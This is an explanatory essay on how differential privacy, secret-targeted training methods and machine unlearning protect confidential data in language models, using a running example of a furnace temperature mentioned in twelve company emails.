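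To see what this means for the furnace, take an outsider who knows only that the secret is a four-digit number and considers all 10,000 possibilities equally likely. The company trains its model with an ε of 1, a δ of 0, the email as the privacy unit and replace-one adjacency. The outsider may inspect the finished model and may even know every other word in the archive. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the outsider should give to the true figure after seeing the model are the earlier odds, 1 to 9,999, multiplied by the ratio of how probable that model is under the true figure and under the alternatives. Differential privacy limits this ratio to e^(kε), so

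new odds ≤ e^(kε) × 1/9,999

| Emails containing the figure | Largest possible factor | Highest probability the outsider could reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.027% |
| 3 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 6 | 403 | 3.9% |
| 9 | 8,103 | 45% |
| 12 | 162,755 | 94% |

If only one email contains the figure, the outsider's probability of identifying it can rise from 1 in 10,000 to at most about 2.7 in 10,000, which is useless for copying the process. If twelve emails contain it, the limit is about 94%. For the better-informed competitor in the earlier example, who has 64 candidate temperatures, the limit is about 4% with one email and 99.96% with twelve.

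These are upper bounds, so the 94% means only that the guarantee no longer rules out near-certainty. The model might still reveal nothing, since a training method that ignored the emails would satisfy the same inequality. To reach the bound, the method would have to leak as much as the definition permits at every link in the chain. Chua and colleagues note that tighter group bounds exist for DP-SGD, and they use one in their experiments.

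The company could restore the single-email bound by training with an ε of 1/12, but it would have to know in advance that twelve emails contain the figure and add much more noise. Brown and colleagues regard the lack of an upper limit on k as a basic problem for differential privacy in language.

### Why a user-level guarantee doesn't help

If one engineer had written all twelve emails, making the user the privacy unit would group them into a single unit and lower the limit from 94% to 0.027%. With twelve authors, the same change leaves k at 12 and the limit at 94%.

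According to Brown and colleagues, differential privacy protects a person's privacy as much as withholding that person's data would. This guarantee is useful for something like a search history, which usually exists only in one user's records, but it does little to protect the temperature, which eleven colleagues' emails also contain.

DP-SGD is meant to learn what many records have in common. It clips each email's gradient separately, so if all twelve emails fall into one batch and their gradients point in the same direction, they can shift the total by 12 when C is 1, while the noise stays the same size. A model learns grammar under DP-SGD in the same way, from many small gradients that point in the same direction. DP-SGD does not distinguish confidential shared facts from other shared facts, so if a dozen emails mention the furnace temperature and another dozen mention when the canteen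 closes, the guarantee is the same for both facts. Enough noise to hide every fact that twelve employees know would also hide much of what the company wanted the model to learn.

### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters trained from the start with differential privacy. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives the privacy unit as a sequence of 1,024 tokens, with ε at most 2.0 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google trained the model on the same mixture of web pages, code and scientific articles it had used for its Gemma 2 models, about 13 trillion tokens in total. Each batch contained about 518,000 sequences, because larger batches dilute the noise.

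The sequences don't correspond to documents or people. Google's program split long documents across sequences and packed short ones together. It also sampled some documents up to seven times, and repeated sequences count as separate units under the guarantee. For a short document that appeared in seven sequences, the simple group bound would be e^14 (about 1.2 million), compared with e^2 (about 7) for a single sequence.

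Google checked for memorization on about a million training samples with the usual extraction test, which gives a model 50 tokens from a sample and checks whether it produces the next 50. Google counted exact matches and near matches, in which up to 10% of the continuation differed. It detected no memorization in VaultGemma, but found some in every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy.

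Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain the limits of this result in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model. They write that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model has essentially not learned it, and its answers will be statistically similar to those of a model never trained on that sequence, but if many sequences contain information about the fact, the model can generally provide it. They add that user-level protection would be better where developers can tell which data belongs to which user. Even user-level protection would leave shared secrets exposed, as the twelve emails show.

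A test by outside researchers supports the distinction. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi chose 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma2-2B, which has about twice as many parameters and was trained with a similar recipe. With five attempts per passage, the figures were 9.8% and 13.6%. Diwan and colleagues argue that Google's random sample consisted mostly of text that occurred only once, which models rarely memorize anyway.

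Nobody outside Google can confirm whether, or how often, these passages appeared in VaultGemma's training data. Some may have been predictable, but predictability can't explain every case. Given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of characters that looks random, the model produced the second half. These results don't violate the guarantee, which never covered text that recurs across sequences, but they show why a test on randomly chosen passages is poor evidence about repeated content.

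The protection also made VaultGemma less capable. It scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 of the same size and 6.0% for the much older GPT-2. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had several models write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics and checked the individual claims. On average, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for Gemma2-2B.

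No larger model appears to have been pretrained this way since. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software behind VaultGemma, reports that Google has fine-tuned larger models, with several billion parameters, under differential privacy. Fine-tuning adapts an existing model to new data, and only that new data is protected. If the original model had already memorized someone's address, private fine-tuning would not remove it.

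### When weak guarantees work anyway

In practice, training with differential privacy often prevents leaks that its formal guarantee would allow. Carlini and colleagues planted one secret number in the training data of a small language model and measured its exposure. An exposure of 1 is typical of a number the model has never seen. They repeated the training with different amounts of noise. The table shows some of their results. A lower test loss means a more accurate model.

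| ε | Exposure of the secret | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.1 | 1.69 |
| 5.26 | 1.8 | 1.41 |
| 89 | 2.1 | 1.34 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 2.8 | 1.26 |
| No differential privacy | 31.0 | 1.17 |

Without differential privacy, the researchers could extract the secret. With an ε of a billion, the guarantee was mathematically worthless, but clipping and a tiny amount of noise were still enough to bring the secret's exposure close to that of an unplanted number. The model was nearly as accurate as the unprotected one.

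One explanation is that ε describes the worst case, because the guarantee has to hold for every dataset, even against an attacker who knows all the records but one. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) analyses attackers who are less certain about the data. For one method with an ε of 7.5, it calculates that such an attacker could correctly tell whether a record was included at most 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The worst-case bound for the same ε is above 99.9%. Similarly, *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports that attacks on a current Llama model with 1 billion parameters came close to chance after private fine-tuning with an ε of 10. Part of that protection probably came from the fine-tuning method, which changed only a small set of added parameters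 and so limits memorization by itself.

Other researchers are more sceptical of a large ε. *Stolen Memories* (2019) tested an attack that uses the model's parameters and concluded that developers cannot take the practical benefits of a large ε for granted. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* objects on principle, because the attraction of a formal guarantee is that nobody has to measure the risk afterwards. If ε is so large that the guarantee means nothing, the developer has to test the model anyway.

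Most of this encouraging evidence does not address the manufacturer's question, because Carlini and colleagues planted their secret only once and membership attacks target single records. Two experiments with repeated content are more relevant, but their thresholds differ greatly.

*Wide Network Learning with Differential Privacy* (2021) planted a phrase in the training data and found that signs of memorization began somewhere between 9 and 15 copies. It uses group privacy to estimate from this result an effective ε of 0.07 to 0.11 per copy. If the manufacturer's training leaked at that rate, twelve emails would raise the outsider's probability from 1 in 10,000 to no more than about 4 in 10,000, far below the 94% bound. But this estimate comes from one experiment and is not a guarantee, and a better attack might detect the phrase with fewer copies.

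Ramesh and colleagues found a much higher threshold. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, and repeated each fact up to 60 times per pass over the data. Without noise, the model learned even facts that occurred once per pass. At an ε of 30, it learned only those that occurred 60 times per pass. At an ε of 13 or less, it learned none of the facts, although the formal guarantee would have allowed it to learn one from a single record.

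Twelve emails look safe by that standard, but Ramesh and colleagues measured whether the model gave the right answer a high probability. A competitor with a list of 64 temperatures could benefit from a much smaller increase in probability. The threshold also depends on the rest of the training. VaultGemma, with an ε of 2, learned many common facts from its far larger dataset. The manufacturer could estimate its own risk by planting a false temperature in twelve differently worded emails, rather than just one, and measuring its exposure after training.

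### Can copyright protection be reduced to differential privacy?

Researchers have had a similar argument about copyright. Suppose a model trained without a certain novel would almost never produce a passage resembling it. Under differential privacy, adding the novel to the training data can raise that probability to at most e^ε times its original value, plus δ. If ε and δ are small, the model will still almost never produce the passage. This bound alone does not show that differential privacy prevents infringement.

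*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) argues that such guarantees protect both too much and too little. They protect too much because copyright covers an author's original expression but leaves facts and ideas free for others to use. It also permits some uses of the expression itself, such as short quotations and parodies. Copyright law is meant to let later authors learn from earlier works, while differential privacy limits the influence of every work. The guarantees protect too little because a model that never trained on a novel may have trained on another text that copies from it.

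The second objection is the same problem as the twelve emails, with passages from a novel instead of a temperature. The first objection works differently for the manufacturer, which wants a guarantee that extends to facts, because 1,140 °C is a fact and copyright would not protect it. Elkin-Koren and colleagues contrast copyright with privacy by saying that privacy protects content. Differential privacy protects content only when it is confined to one unit or very few.

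*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) proposes "near access-freeness", an alternative to differential privacy that drops some of its requirements. For each copyrighted work, it limits how much more likely the model can be to produce any output than a "safe" model trained without that work. It doesn't limit what the parameters contain. A model that stored its entire training set would completely violate differential privacy, but it might not infringe copyright if it never output anything similar to the protected works.

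*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that near access-freeness is not enough to stop a model from reproducing protected text. It limits each answer separately, so a user can assemble a protected text from the answers to many prompts. In another construction, a single prompt containing only the unprotected ideas of a work makes the model output the work word for word. Differential privacy protects better against repeated prompting because its limit applies to the model's parameters, and so to all the answers together.

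Cohen proposes a different standard, modelled on the "clean rooms" in which engineers develop a product without seeing a competitor's design. It requires that users who would be unlikely to copy a work with a model trained without that work or anything derived from it also be unlikely to copy it with the real model. Cohen proves that differentially private training meets this standard if the dataset is "golden", meaning that at most one item derives from any given copyrighted work. Cohen agrees with Elkin-Koren and colleagues that copyright cannot be reduced to privacy, but calls it a straw man to say that either proposal tries to do this.

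Cohen's proof relies heavily on the condition on the dataset, which sets k to 1. Cohen accepts that this condition is unrealistic for the huge collections used in pretraining, where reviews, quotations and pirated copies repeat the same expression, but suggests that it may be practical in some smaller settings. A company could try something similar with its email archive by finding every email that mentions the furnace temperature and keeping only one. But once it had found them all, it could instead blank out the temperature in each, which is closer to the definitions that protect a named secret directly.

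## Can training protect a particular secret instead of a particular record?

If the manufacturer finds all twelve emails and blanks out the furnace temperature in each, its model cannot copy the figure from them. But finding them all is hard, because a company's archive is too large to read by hand and search programs miss things. Several research groups have therefore designed training methods that start from a list of secrets instead of a privacy unit, and some of these methods also partially protect secrets that the search missed.

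### Replacing the secret with a blank

Zhao and colleagues define confidentiality by comparing two datasets. D contains a secret x, which is a continuous stretch of text in one record. D′ is the same dataset with a blank in place of x. A training method A makes x (ε, δ)-confidential if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

This is the inequality from differential privacy, except that the two datasets differ only in the secret, and both contain the rest of the email. A competitor who has 64 candidate temperatures and no other hint guesses correctly 1.6% of the time with a model trained on the blank. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, training on the real figure can raise this to at most about 4.2%.

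If a program blanks out every secret before training, D and D′ become the same file, so ε and δ are both 0 and confidentiality is complete. The training still isn't differentially private, because the archives with and without the technician's email differ by a whole email even after the blanking. Ordinary training adds no noise to hide that difference, so someone with a copy of the email might be able to show that the company used it.

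For a secret that occurs in several records, Zhao and colleagues compare the dataset with a version in which every copy is blanked out. The limit grows to e^(kε), as it does for a group of k records under differential privacy, but here k counts only the copies that the program failed to blank out. If the program misses one of the twelve temperatures, the limit is e^ε, and if it misses three, the limit is e^(3ε).

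### Noise for the sensitive words only

Zhao and colleagues were responding to *Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling* (Shi, Cui and colleagues, 2021). Selective differential privacy relies on a "policy function", a rule that labels each token as sensitive or not. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ only in the sensitive tokens of one record, for example if a temperature is 1,140 °C in one and 1,210 °C in the other. The guarantee doesn't limit what the model reveals about the remaining tokens.

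To provide this guarantee, the training program uses ordinary steps on the unlabelled parts of a text and DP-SGD's clipping and noise on the labelled parts. Shi and colleagues built it for recurrent networks, an older type of language model that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The summary could carry a secret into the next unprotected step, so the program adds noise to it as well.

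When few tokens are sensitive, the selective method keeps much of the accuracy that DP-SGD loses. Shi and colleagues labelled every digit in a set of Wikipedia articles as sensitive, which covered 2.8% of the tokens. At an ε of about 4.9, perplexity was 160 with the selective method and 306 with DP-SGD, compared with 61 for a model without protection. In simulated customer-service conversations, where 18.3% of the tokens were sensitive, the gap was much smaller, with a perplexity of 10.4 for the selective method and 11.8 for DP-SGD. However, ε limits different things in the two methods, and some of the same researchers later called the two values incomparable.

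The guarantee covers only the secrets that the labelling rule catches, because the program trains on the rest without noise. Zhao and colleagues tested this by planting ten random six-digit numbers in the training data, twenty times each, and varying the share of secrets that the labelling missed, from none to half. Once it missed any, the numbers' exposure under selective differential privacy was about as high as in a model trained without noise.

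Perfect labels would prevent this, but Zhao and colleagues point out that a developer who had them could simply blank out the secrets. Shi and colleagues had argued that noisy training might still teach the model what a phone number looks like, which a blank can't do. This could matter for a customer-service assistant. The manufacturer doesn't want its model to learn anything about the temperature, so blanking it out is better.

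### Confidentially Redacted Training

Zhao and colleagues designed their own method, Confidentially Redacted Training, for imperfect labels. It uses two programs to detect secrets. One tries to balance missed secrets against false alarms, and the other is so cautious that it flags almost anything suspicious. When the researchers labelled 200 examples by hand to check them, the balanced detector found 90% of the secrets with few false alarms, and the cautious one found all of them with many. The method has four steps:

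1. The program cuts the text into sequences and removes duplicates, leaving a blank in place of every copy after the first.
2. The balanced detector searches the remaining text, and the program blanks out whatever it finds.
3. Every sequence that contains a blank, or anything the cautious detector flags, goes into a private set. All other sequences go into a public set.
4. In each pass over the data, the program trains on the public set in the ordinary way and on the private set with DP-SGD.

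If the balanced detector misses the temperature in the technician's email, the cautious one may still flag the sentence because it contains a number. The figure then affects the model only through clipped and noisy gradients. Sentences about the shift rota that neither detector flags go into the public set, where they don't reduce accuracy.

Training needs to add noise even for sentences whose secret has already been removed, because the guarantee compares a sentence containing a missed secret with the same sentence containing a blank. If one version went through DP-SGD and the other through ordinary training, that difference could show which version the company had used.

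To calculate the overall guarantee, let γ be the share of secrets that the balanced detector misses and ε the protection that DP-SGD gives them. For a secret drawn at random, the combined value is

ε′ = log(1 + γ(e^ε − 1))

With an ε of 2, a detector that misses 5% of secrets lowers the effective ε to about 0.28. For the 95% it finds, the two versions of the data are identical, so the ratio between the probabilities is 1. For the other 5%, DP-SGD allows a ratio of up to e², or about 7.39. The average ratio is therefore at most 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 7.39 ≈ 1.32, and the natural logarithm of 1.32 is about 0.28.

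This much smaller number is an average over secrets, and it doesn't mean the ones the detector missed are any better protected. A competitor with 64 candidates could guess a blanked-out temperature 1.6% of the time and one the detector missed up to 11.5% of the time. The averaged guarantee puts the limit at about 2.1%, which applies only to someone who doesn't know whether the detector missed this particular secret.

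The formula also assumes that the cautious detector catches every missed secret, so that it still goes through DP-SGD. If both detectors overlook a secret, the program trains on it without noise. Zhao and colleagues add the share of such secrets to δ. If the cautious detector overlooked 1% of all secrets, δ would be at least 0.01, a very weak guarantee by the usual standards.

Another problem arises when a secret is repeated in different words. A detector that doesn't recognise furnace temperatures would probably miss all twelve mentions for the same reason. If it does, an ε of 2 per email becomes 24 for the group. Averaging over a 5% chance that the detector misses them all lowers the group value only to about 21, which still guarantees practically nothing.

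Zhao and colleagues trained a small recurrent network and a small version of GPT-2 on two collections of about 10,000 conversations each, one written by people and the other simulated. With their method, the exposure of the planted numbers stayed close to 0, out of a maximum of 19.9, even when the balanced detector missed half the secrets. Membership tests did hardly better than guessing, even when a test pooled evidence from twenty sentences at a time. The GPT-2 model's perplexity was close to that of the unprotected version.

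These results are encouraging for missed secrets, but the twenty copies of each planted number were identical. The researchers removed duplicates by exact matching, which can reduce twenty identical sentences to one but would leave all twelve of the manufacturer's emails in place.

### Separate limits for separate secrets

*Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a trading company that adapts a code-completion model to its own software. Programmers need the model to complete code that uses the company's internal libraries, but teams working on different trading algorithms keep their code secret from one another. Without safeguards, any employee might be able to prompt the model into reproducing another team's algorithm.

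Ganesh and colleagues argue that because the company owns both the data and the model, it can do without some of the protection that differential privacy gives outsiders. An outsider who supplies data has no stake in the model's quality and will always ask for the strongest protection, but the company may accept more risk to a minor secret in return for a better model.

The definition starts with a list of secrets and a record of which training examples contain each one, and treats both as public. Employees may know that a file called "secret_investment.py" exists, as long as they can't learn its contents from the model. For each secret, the company sets p, the highest probability that an attacker could guess it without the model, and r, the highest probability the company will tolerate once the attacker has the model. A file of routine tools can have a higher r than the investment file.

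This definition protects content but not identity privacy. If the manufacturer adopted it, the list of emails that mention the furnace temperature would count as public, and that list would include the technician's complaint.

DP-SGD normally applies the same noise level throughout a training run, so the secret that occurs most often relative to its limit determines the noise for everything else. Ganesh and colleagues reduce how often the model sees such secrets. Their program gives each example i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, which determines how likely the example is to enter a batch. It chooses the weights by linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under a set of linear limits:

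maximise the sum of all wᵢ, so that for each secret j, the weights of the examples containing it add up to at most c × μⱼ

Here μ measures how far the company allows r to rise above p:

μ = r log(r/p) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − p))

The company tunes the constant c. A low value discards most of the data, and raising c keeps more examples but requires more noise. Once the program has the weights, it finds the smallest amount of noise that keeps every secret within its limit.

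For the furnace, p is 1/64. If the company tolerates an r of 5%, μ is about 0.024. For a less damaging secret with the same p and an r of 20%, μ is about 0.34, so the examples containing it may have 14 times as much total weight. If c is large enough for the twelve emails containing the temperature to have a total weight of 3, the program could give each email a weight of 0.25, or keep three at full weight and drop the other nine. These solutions are equally good if the emails contain no other secrets.

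Companies can't publish their real secrets for research, so Ganesh and colleagues tested the method on the abstracts of 1.7 million scientific papers. They treated 100,000 rare words as secrets, each found in roughly 50 to 100 abstracts. For each word, they set p at one in ten billion and chose r at random between 0.02% and 0.1%. They then trained a very small language model, with and without the weighting, to fill in missing words.

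Compared with DP-SGD on the full dataset under the same limits, the weighting reduced the necessary noise about eightfold and the test loss by about 7.5%. Discarding examples raised the loss by only about 0.04 in training without noise, and the benefit of less noise clearly outweighed this increase.

The researchers did not attack these models to see whether the "secrets" leaked, so the evidence for the protection is the proof. To imitate a larger training run, they calculated the noise as if the dataset and batches were ten times their real size. Because each secret was a single word, a simple search could find every occurrence.

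### Finding every mention

Ganesh and colleagues write that defining the secrets and finding them in the data may be the hardest part of using their method. For software, they suggest tracing which files import a library that contains a secret algorithm, or which files the members of a sensitive project have edited. Emails have fewer such clues. A search for "1,140" would find the engineer's furnace booking but miss a colleague's email that gave the temperature as "2,084 °F", or said that the furnace runs 60 degrees hotter than the old one, which ran at 1,080.

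Such omissions affect the two methods differently. In Confidentially Redacted Training, a detector that flags every number would send the Fahrenheit figure to the private set, where DP-SGD would protect it. In Ganesh and colleagues' method, every example gets noise, but the program calculates the amount from the list. If five of the twelve emails are missing from the list, the program sets the noise for seven, and the limit on guessing the temperature no longer holds.

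Personal secrets are even harder to mark. In *Just Fine-tune Twice*, Shi, Shea and colleagues (2022) ran four automatic detectors on the conversation about Alice's divorce. The simplest, which looks for names, organisations, dates and places, hid Alice's name but still revealed that somebody was getting divorced and left Bob's question about custody of the children intact. A broader one that also removes pronouns, subjects and objects made the custody question meaningless but left the word "divorced". Only the broadest detector, which also removes verbs, hid the divorce, because it mistook the adjective "divorced" for a verb.

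The same detector removed 45% of the tokens in Wikipedia articles. GPT-2 trained on the remaining text had a perplexity of 54.3, compared with 20.5 after training on the full text without protection. Shi and colleagues' method then trains the model again on the original text with DP-SGD, which lowered perplexity to 27.2, about the same as DP-SGD alone. Detection this broad therefore removed the advantage of protecting secrets selectively.

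The paper also proposes adding a little noise during the first round of training to protect secrets that the detector misses. In a test, the detector was set to ignore a number that occurred ten times in the data. The number's exposure rose without the extra noise but stayed low with it. The paper still warns that a detector that misses a repeated secret once will probably miss it every time, and recommends removing duplicates first.

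*Adaptive Token-Weighted Differential Privacy for LLMs* (Yu, Singh and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same detectors and adds human checks. Before each pass over the data, people review a random 1% of the sentences, and GPT-4o also checks that sample for anything sensitive. This can correct errors that occur throughout a dataset. But the sample has only about an 11% chance of including any of twelve particular sentences, and a reviewer who saw one would have to know that the temperature was secret to flag it.

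Removing duplicates doesn't solve the problem either. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) compared models trained with and without deduplication. For sequences that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original data, deduplication reduced the memorized share from 3.6% to 1.2%. It did not help with sequences that occurred more than about 100 times, possibly because deduplication missed some near-copies.

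A model can memorize a passage almost as well from near-copies as from exact copies. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted ten versions of a 100-token passage into books and trained a model on them. When the versions were identical, a membership test for the passage had an AUC of 0.90. When nine of them each had four tokens replaced, the AUC was still 0.87, compared with 0.59 for a passage inserted only once. Spacing the replacements evenly could keep the near-copies from sharing a stretch of 50 tokens, the length at which common deduplication programs remove text. The manufacturer's emails share even less wording than these passages, so a program that compares wording would not remove them.

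Incomplete redaction can make memorization worse. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a model learned to sort customers' messages to a bank by what the customer wanted. In each planted example, the model also had to output a four-digit code. When the code appeared in the customer's message, the model learned to copy it, and the median exposure of the codes stayed below 1.2 even after 64 repetitions. When the researchers redacted the code in the message but left it in the required output, the model could produce it only by memorizing it, and the median exposure reached the maximum of 13.3 within 16 repetitions.

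The manufacturer could make the same mistake if it trained an assistant to answer emails and its detector redacted the temperature in incoming messages but missed it in the replies. Redacting one secret may also affect others. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing some people's details from the training data can cause a model to memorize other people's.

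Some methods avoid the need for a list by treating rare information as sensitive. In *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling*, Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal (2025) count how many patients' records contain each word. They never train the model to predict a word that occurs in only one patient's records, although the word can still appear as context. In their hospital data, such words made up 60% of the vocabulary but less than 3% of the text. This is a sensible way to keep a word from identifying one patient, but it fails to protect a secret that twelve employees have written down. The company could exclude words used by fewer than thirteen people, but the model would then also stop learning many harmless technical terms.

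A more recent method has a similar limitation. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, split the data into two random halves and train a reference model on one. They then train the final model on the other half and penalise it wherever it gives a token a higher probability than the reference model does. For each token, the training loss is

−log p + w × max(0, log p − log p_ref − t)

where p and p_ref are the probabilities from the final and reference models, w sets the strength of the penalty, and t is a tolerance that the researchers usually set to 0. Anything that both halves teach raises both probabilities and escapes the penalty. A phone number that occurs in only one half raises p alone. In tests on student essays and medical cases, the method reduced memorization nearly to the level of an untrained model with little loss of accuracy, though it offers no formal guarantee.

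Ustaomeroglu and colleagues assume that each record's sensitive information lies in only one half. A random split would almost certainly put some of the twelve emails in each half. Both models could then learn the furnace temperature, and the penalty would treat it like any other shared fact. To avoid this, the manufacturer would have to find all twelve emails and put them in the same half.

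## After data are deleted from a model, can what they said come back?

The methods described so far act before or during training, but people discover many problems afterwards. The technician may leave the company and ask it to delete the email about the drifting furnace, or the company may find that its finished model can output the furnace temperature. An administrator could delete the email from a database, but a model has no separate entry for it. Each email slightly changes many parameters, which also encode everything else the model has learned. Machine unlearning is the attempt to undo the effect of particular data on a trained model.

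### Removing data and suppressing outputs

An unlearning request divides the training data into a forget set, which the model should unlearn, and a retain set, which it keeps. Exact unlearning produces the model that would have resulted from training without the forget set. The simplest method is to delete the forget set and retrain from scratch, but this often takes too much computation for large models. A developer can reduce the computation by training several smaller models on separate portions of the data and combining their answers, so that a deletion affects only one of them, but must set this up before training begins. Approximate unlearning alters the existing model so that it resembles a retrained one.

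In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish removal from suppression, which stops a model or system from outputting information that its parameters may still hold. They trace the original goal of removal to Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which lets people demand that companies erase their personal data. Whether that right covers models trained on the data is still disputed. Once researchers applied unlearning to chatbots, the term also came to include suppression. Bogen and colleagues argue that neither removal nor suppression guarantees the other.

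One of their examples is a phone number. If a developer deletes every record containing the number and retrains, the model still learns what phone numbers look like and could produce that one. This is hardly a leak, since the number would come up only by chance. Their health example is more serious. Suppose a developer deletes one patient's records and retrains, but the records of similar patients remain. If a user then enters the patient's address and other personal details, the model may correctly infer the patient's state of health from what it learned about the others.

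Exact unlearning fulfills the technician's request. After the company deletes the email and retrains, the new model is statistically the same as if the technician had never written it. Someone with a copy of the email cannot tell from the new model whether the archive once contained it. But the new model can still learn the furnace temperature from the other eleven emails. To protect the temperature, the forget set would have to include all twelve emails, whoever wrote them.

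### Retraining without the text

A forget set can be too small even if it includes every exact copy of a text. Liu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence in their study of models that complete text missing from their training data. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. For every document, they gave the model the first 25 tokens and checked whether its most likely continuation matched the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters completed 151,598 of these sequences.

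The researchers then deleted those sequences from the data, trained a new model from scratch and repeated the test. They also tried stricter filters, which deleted any 50-token stretch that shared a shorter run of tokens with one of the sequences.

| What the filter deleted | Training text kept | Deleted sequences the new model still completed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of all 50 tokens | 99.95% | 40.1% |
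| Anything sharing 20 tokens in a row | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| Anything sharing 10 tokens in a row | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| Anything sharing 5 tokens in a row | 69% | 1.1% |

Model size made little difference. With exact matching, the share was 48% for the smallest model and 40% to 41% for the others.

Near-duplicates explain many of the completions. For example, the retrained model could continue a sentence quoting the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution because other pages quoted the same amendment with small differences in wording or capitalisation. Other sequences survived in fragments too short for the filter to catch. Many came from templates, such as web pages that offer "a selection of articles" on some topic and repeat the topic in the next sentence. The prompt already contained the topic, so the model only had to copy it into a sentence that appeared on thousands of similar pages in its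 training data.

Under the strictest filter, most of the sequences the models still completed were predictable, such as the alphabet, the ten times table and lists of American states. Liu and colleagues confirmed this shift towards predictable text with a separate GPT-2 model trained on other data, which could complete a larger share of the remaining sequences as the filter became stricter. They found no case in which a model had reconstructed a deleted text without similar text or a simple pattern to work from.

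Neither 40% nor 1% is therefore the rate at which deleted secrets return, because a model that recites the alphabet reveals no secret, and most of the examples that Liu and colleagues print are public boilerplate. But near-duplicates are a concern for an email archive, because replies often quote the messages they answer. If a colleague's reply quotes the technician's complaint with different line breaks, a search for exact copies could miss it. The retrained model could then learn the technician's words, and perhaps the technician's name, from the reply.

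A later replication found an even higher rate. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 on 210 billion tokens, after removing all exact copies of 1,000 sequences that the original model had memorized. The new model completed 74.4% of them according to the main text, though an appendix gives the share only as above 60%. Many of the sequences were software licences and other standard text that appears on the web in many slightly different versions, which may explain the high rate.

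Liu and colleagues also reversed the experiment to see whether a model could learn a text without ever seeing an intact copy. They took passages of about 250 tokens that were too recent for the models to have seen, and created up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. In one test, they replaced about half the tokens with random ones, at different positions in each version. Even a model with only 0.5 billion parameters learned to reproduce the original word for word. A company that blanks out different parts of a confidential document in different copies could accidentally teach a model the full text in the same way. To prevent this, it would have to blank out the same parts in every copy.

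### What related records still teach

Near-duplicates are an extreme case of something more general: a deleted record can remain predictable because similar records are still in the data. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, measure this with the "deletion floor", the average loss that a retrained model has on the deleted record. They study models that predict numerical properties of materials, where substances with similar crystal structures often have similar properties. If one related record stays in the data, then

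error on the deleted record ≤ error on the related record + difference between the two predictions + difference between the two true values

All three terms on the right can be small even when the model never trained on the deleted record. In artificial data, the researchers deleted one member of a family of related records, retrained the model, and divided its loss on that record by the original model's typical loss on new data. The median ratio was 0.326 when the deleted record had no relatives, 0.041 when one relative remained, and 0.020 when fifteen remained, so the first relative accounted for most of the drop.

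These are simple models that predict numbers, so the eightfold drop may not carry over to language models. But Polat and colleagues also prove a result that holds for any type of model. They measure the difference between an altered model and a retrained one with the same ε that differential privacy uses to compare neighbouring datasets. Suppose the loss runs from 0 to 1 and the retrained model's average loss on the deleted record is 0.1. If a method raises this to 0.5, so that the model appears to have forgotten the record, ε must be at least log(0.5/0.1), or about 1.6, which means the altered model differs measurably from the retrained one.

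The technician and the manufacturer therefore want incompatible results from the same deletion. If the company faithfully unlearns only the technician's email, the model should still predict the temperature as well as the remaining eleven emails allow. If the model predicts it less well than that, the method has not produced the model that retraining without the email would have given.

Deleting all twelve emails may not be enough either, because other records may imply the figure without stating it. For example, a maintenance schedule might list the furnace alarm temperature as 1,165 °C, and a manual might give the alarm setting as 25 degrees above the working temperature. Anyone who learns both facts from the model can calculate the secret working temperature.

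Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, developed a test for this kind of inference. They ask the unlearned model about facts related to the deleted one, keep those it affirms with enough confidence, and use a stronger language model to judge whether the deleted fact follows. For example, a model might no longer state that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still affirm that it has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. Weaker clues can together make a deleted fact likely without proving it. Someone who attends board meetings and signs executive decisions, for instance, probably runs the company. Wei and colleagues found that testing only for the deleted fact overestimates how much unlearning removes.

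Unlearning the supporting facts as well could make the deleted fact harder to infer, but a model that unlearned everything related to the furnace would be useless to the people who run the furnace. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, try to remove as little as possible. Their program searches for chains of facts that lead to the deleted one and rates each chain by the fact the model is least confident about. It then chooses which facts to remove, taking the set with the lowest total confidence that would break every chain it has found. To forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings in the *Harry Potter* books, for example, the model might have to forget who the father of one of them is. In their experiments, this method made the deleted facts harder to infer than unlearning them alone did, and it did less damage than unlearning every supporting fact.

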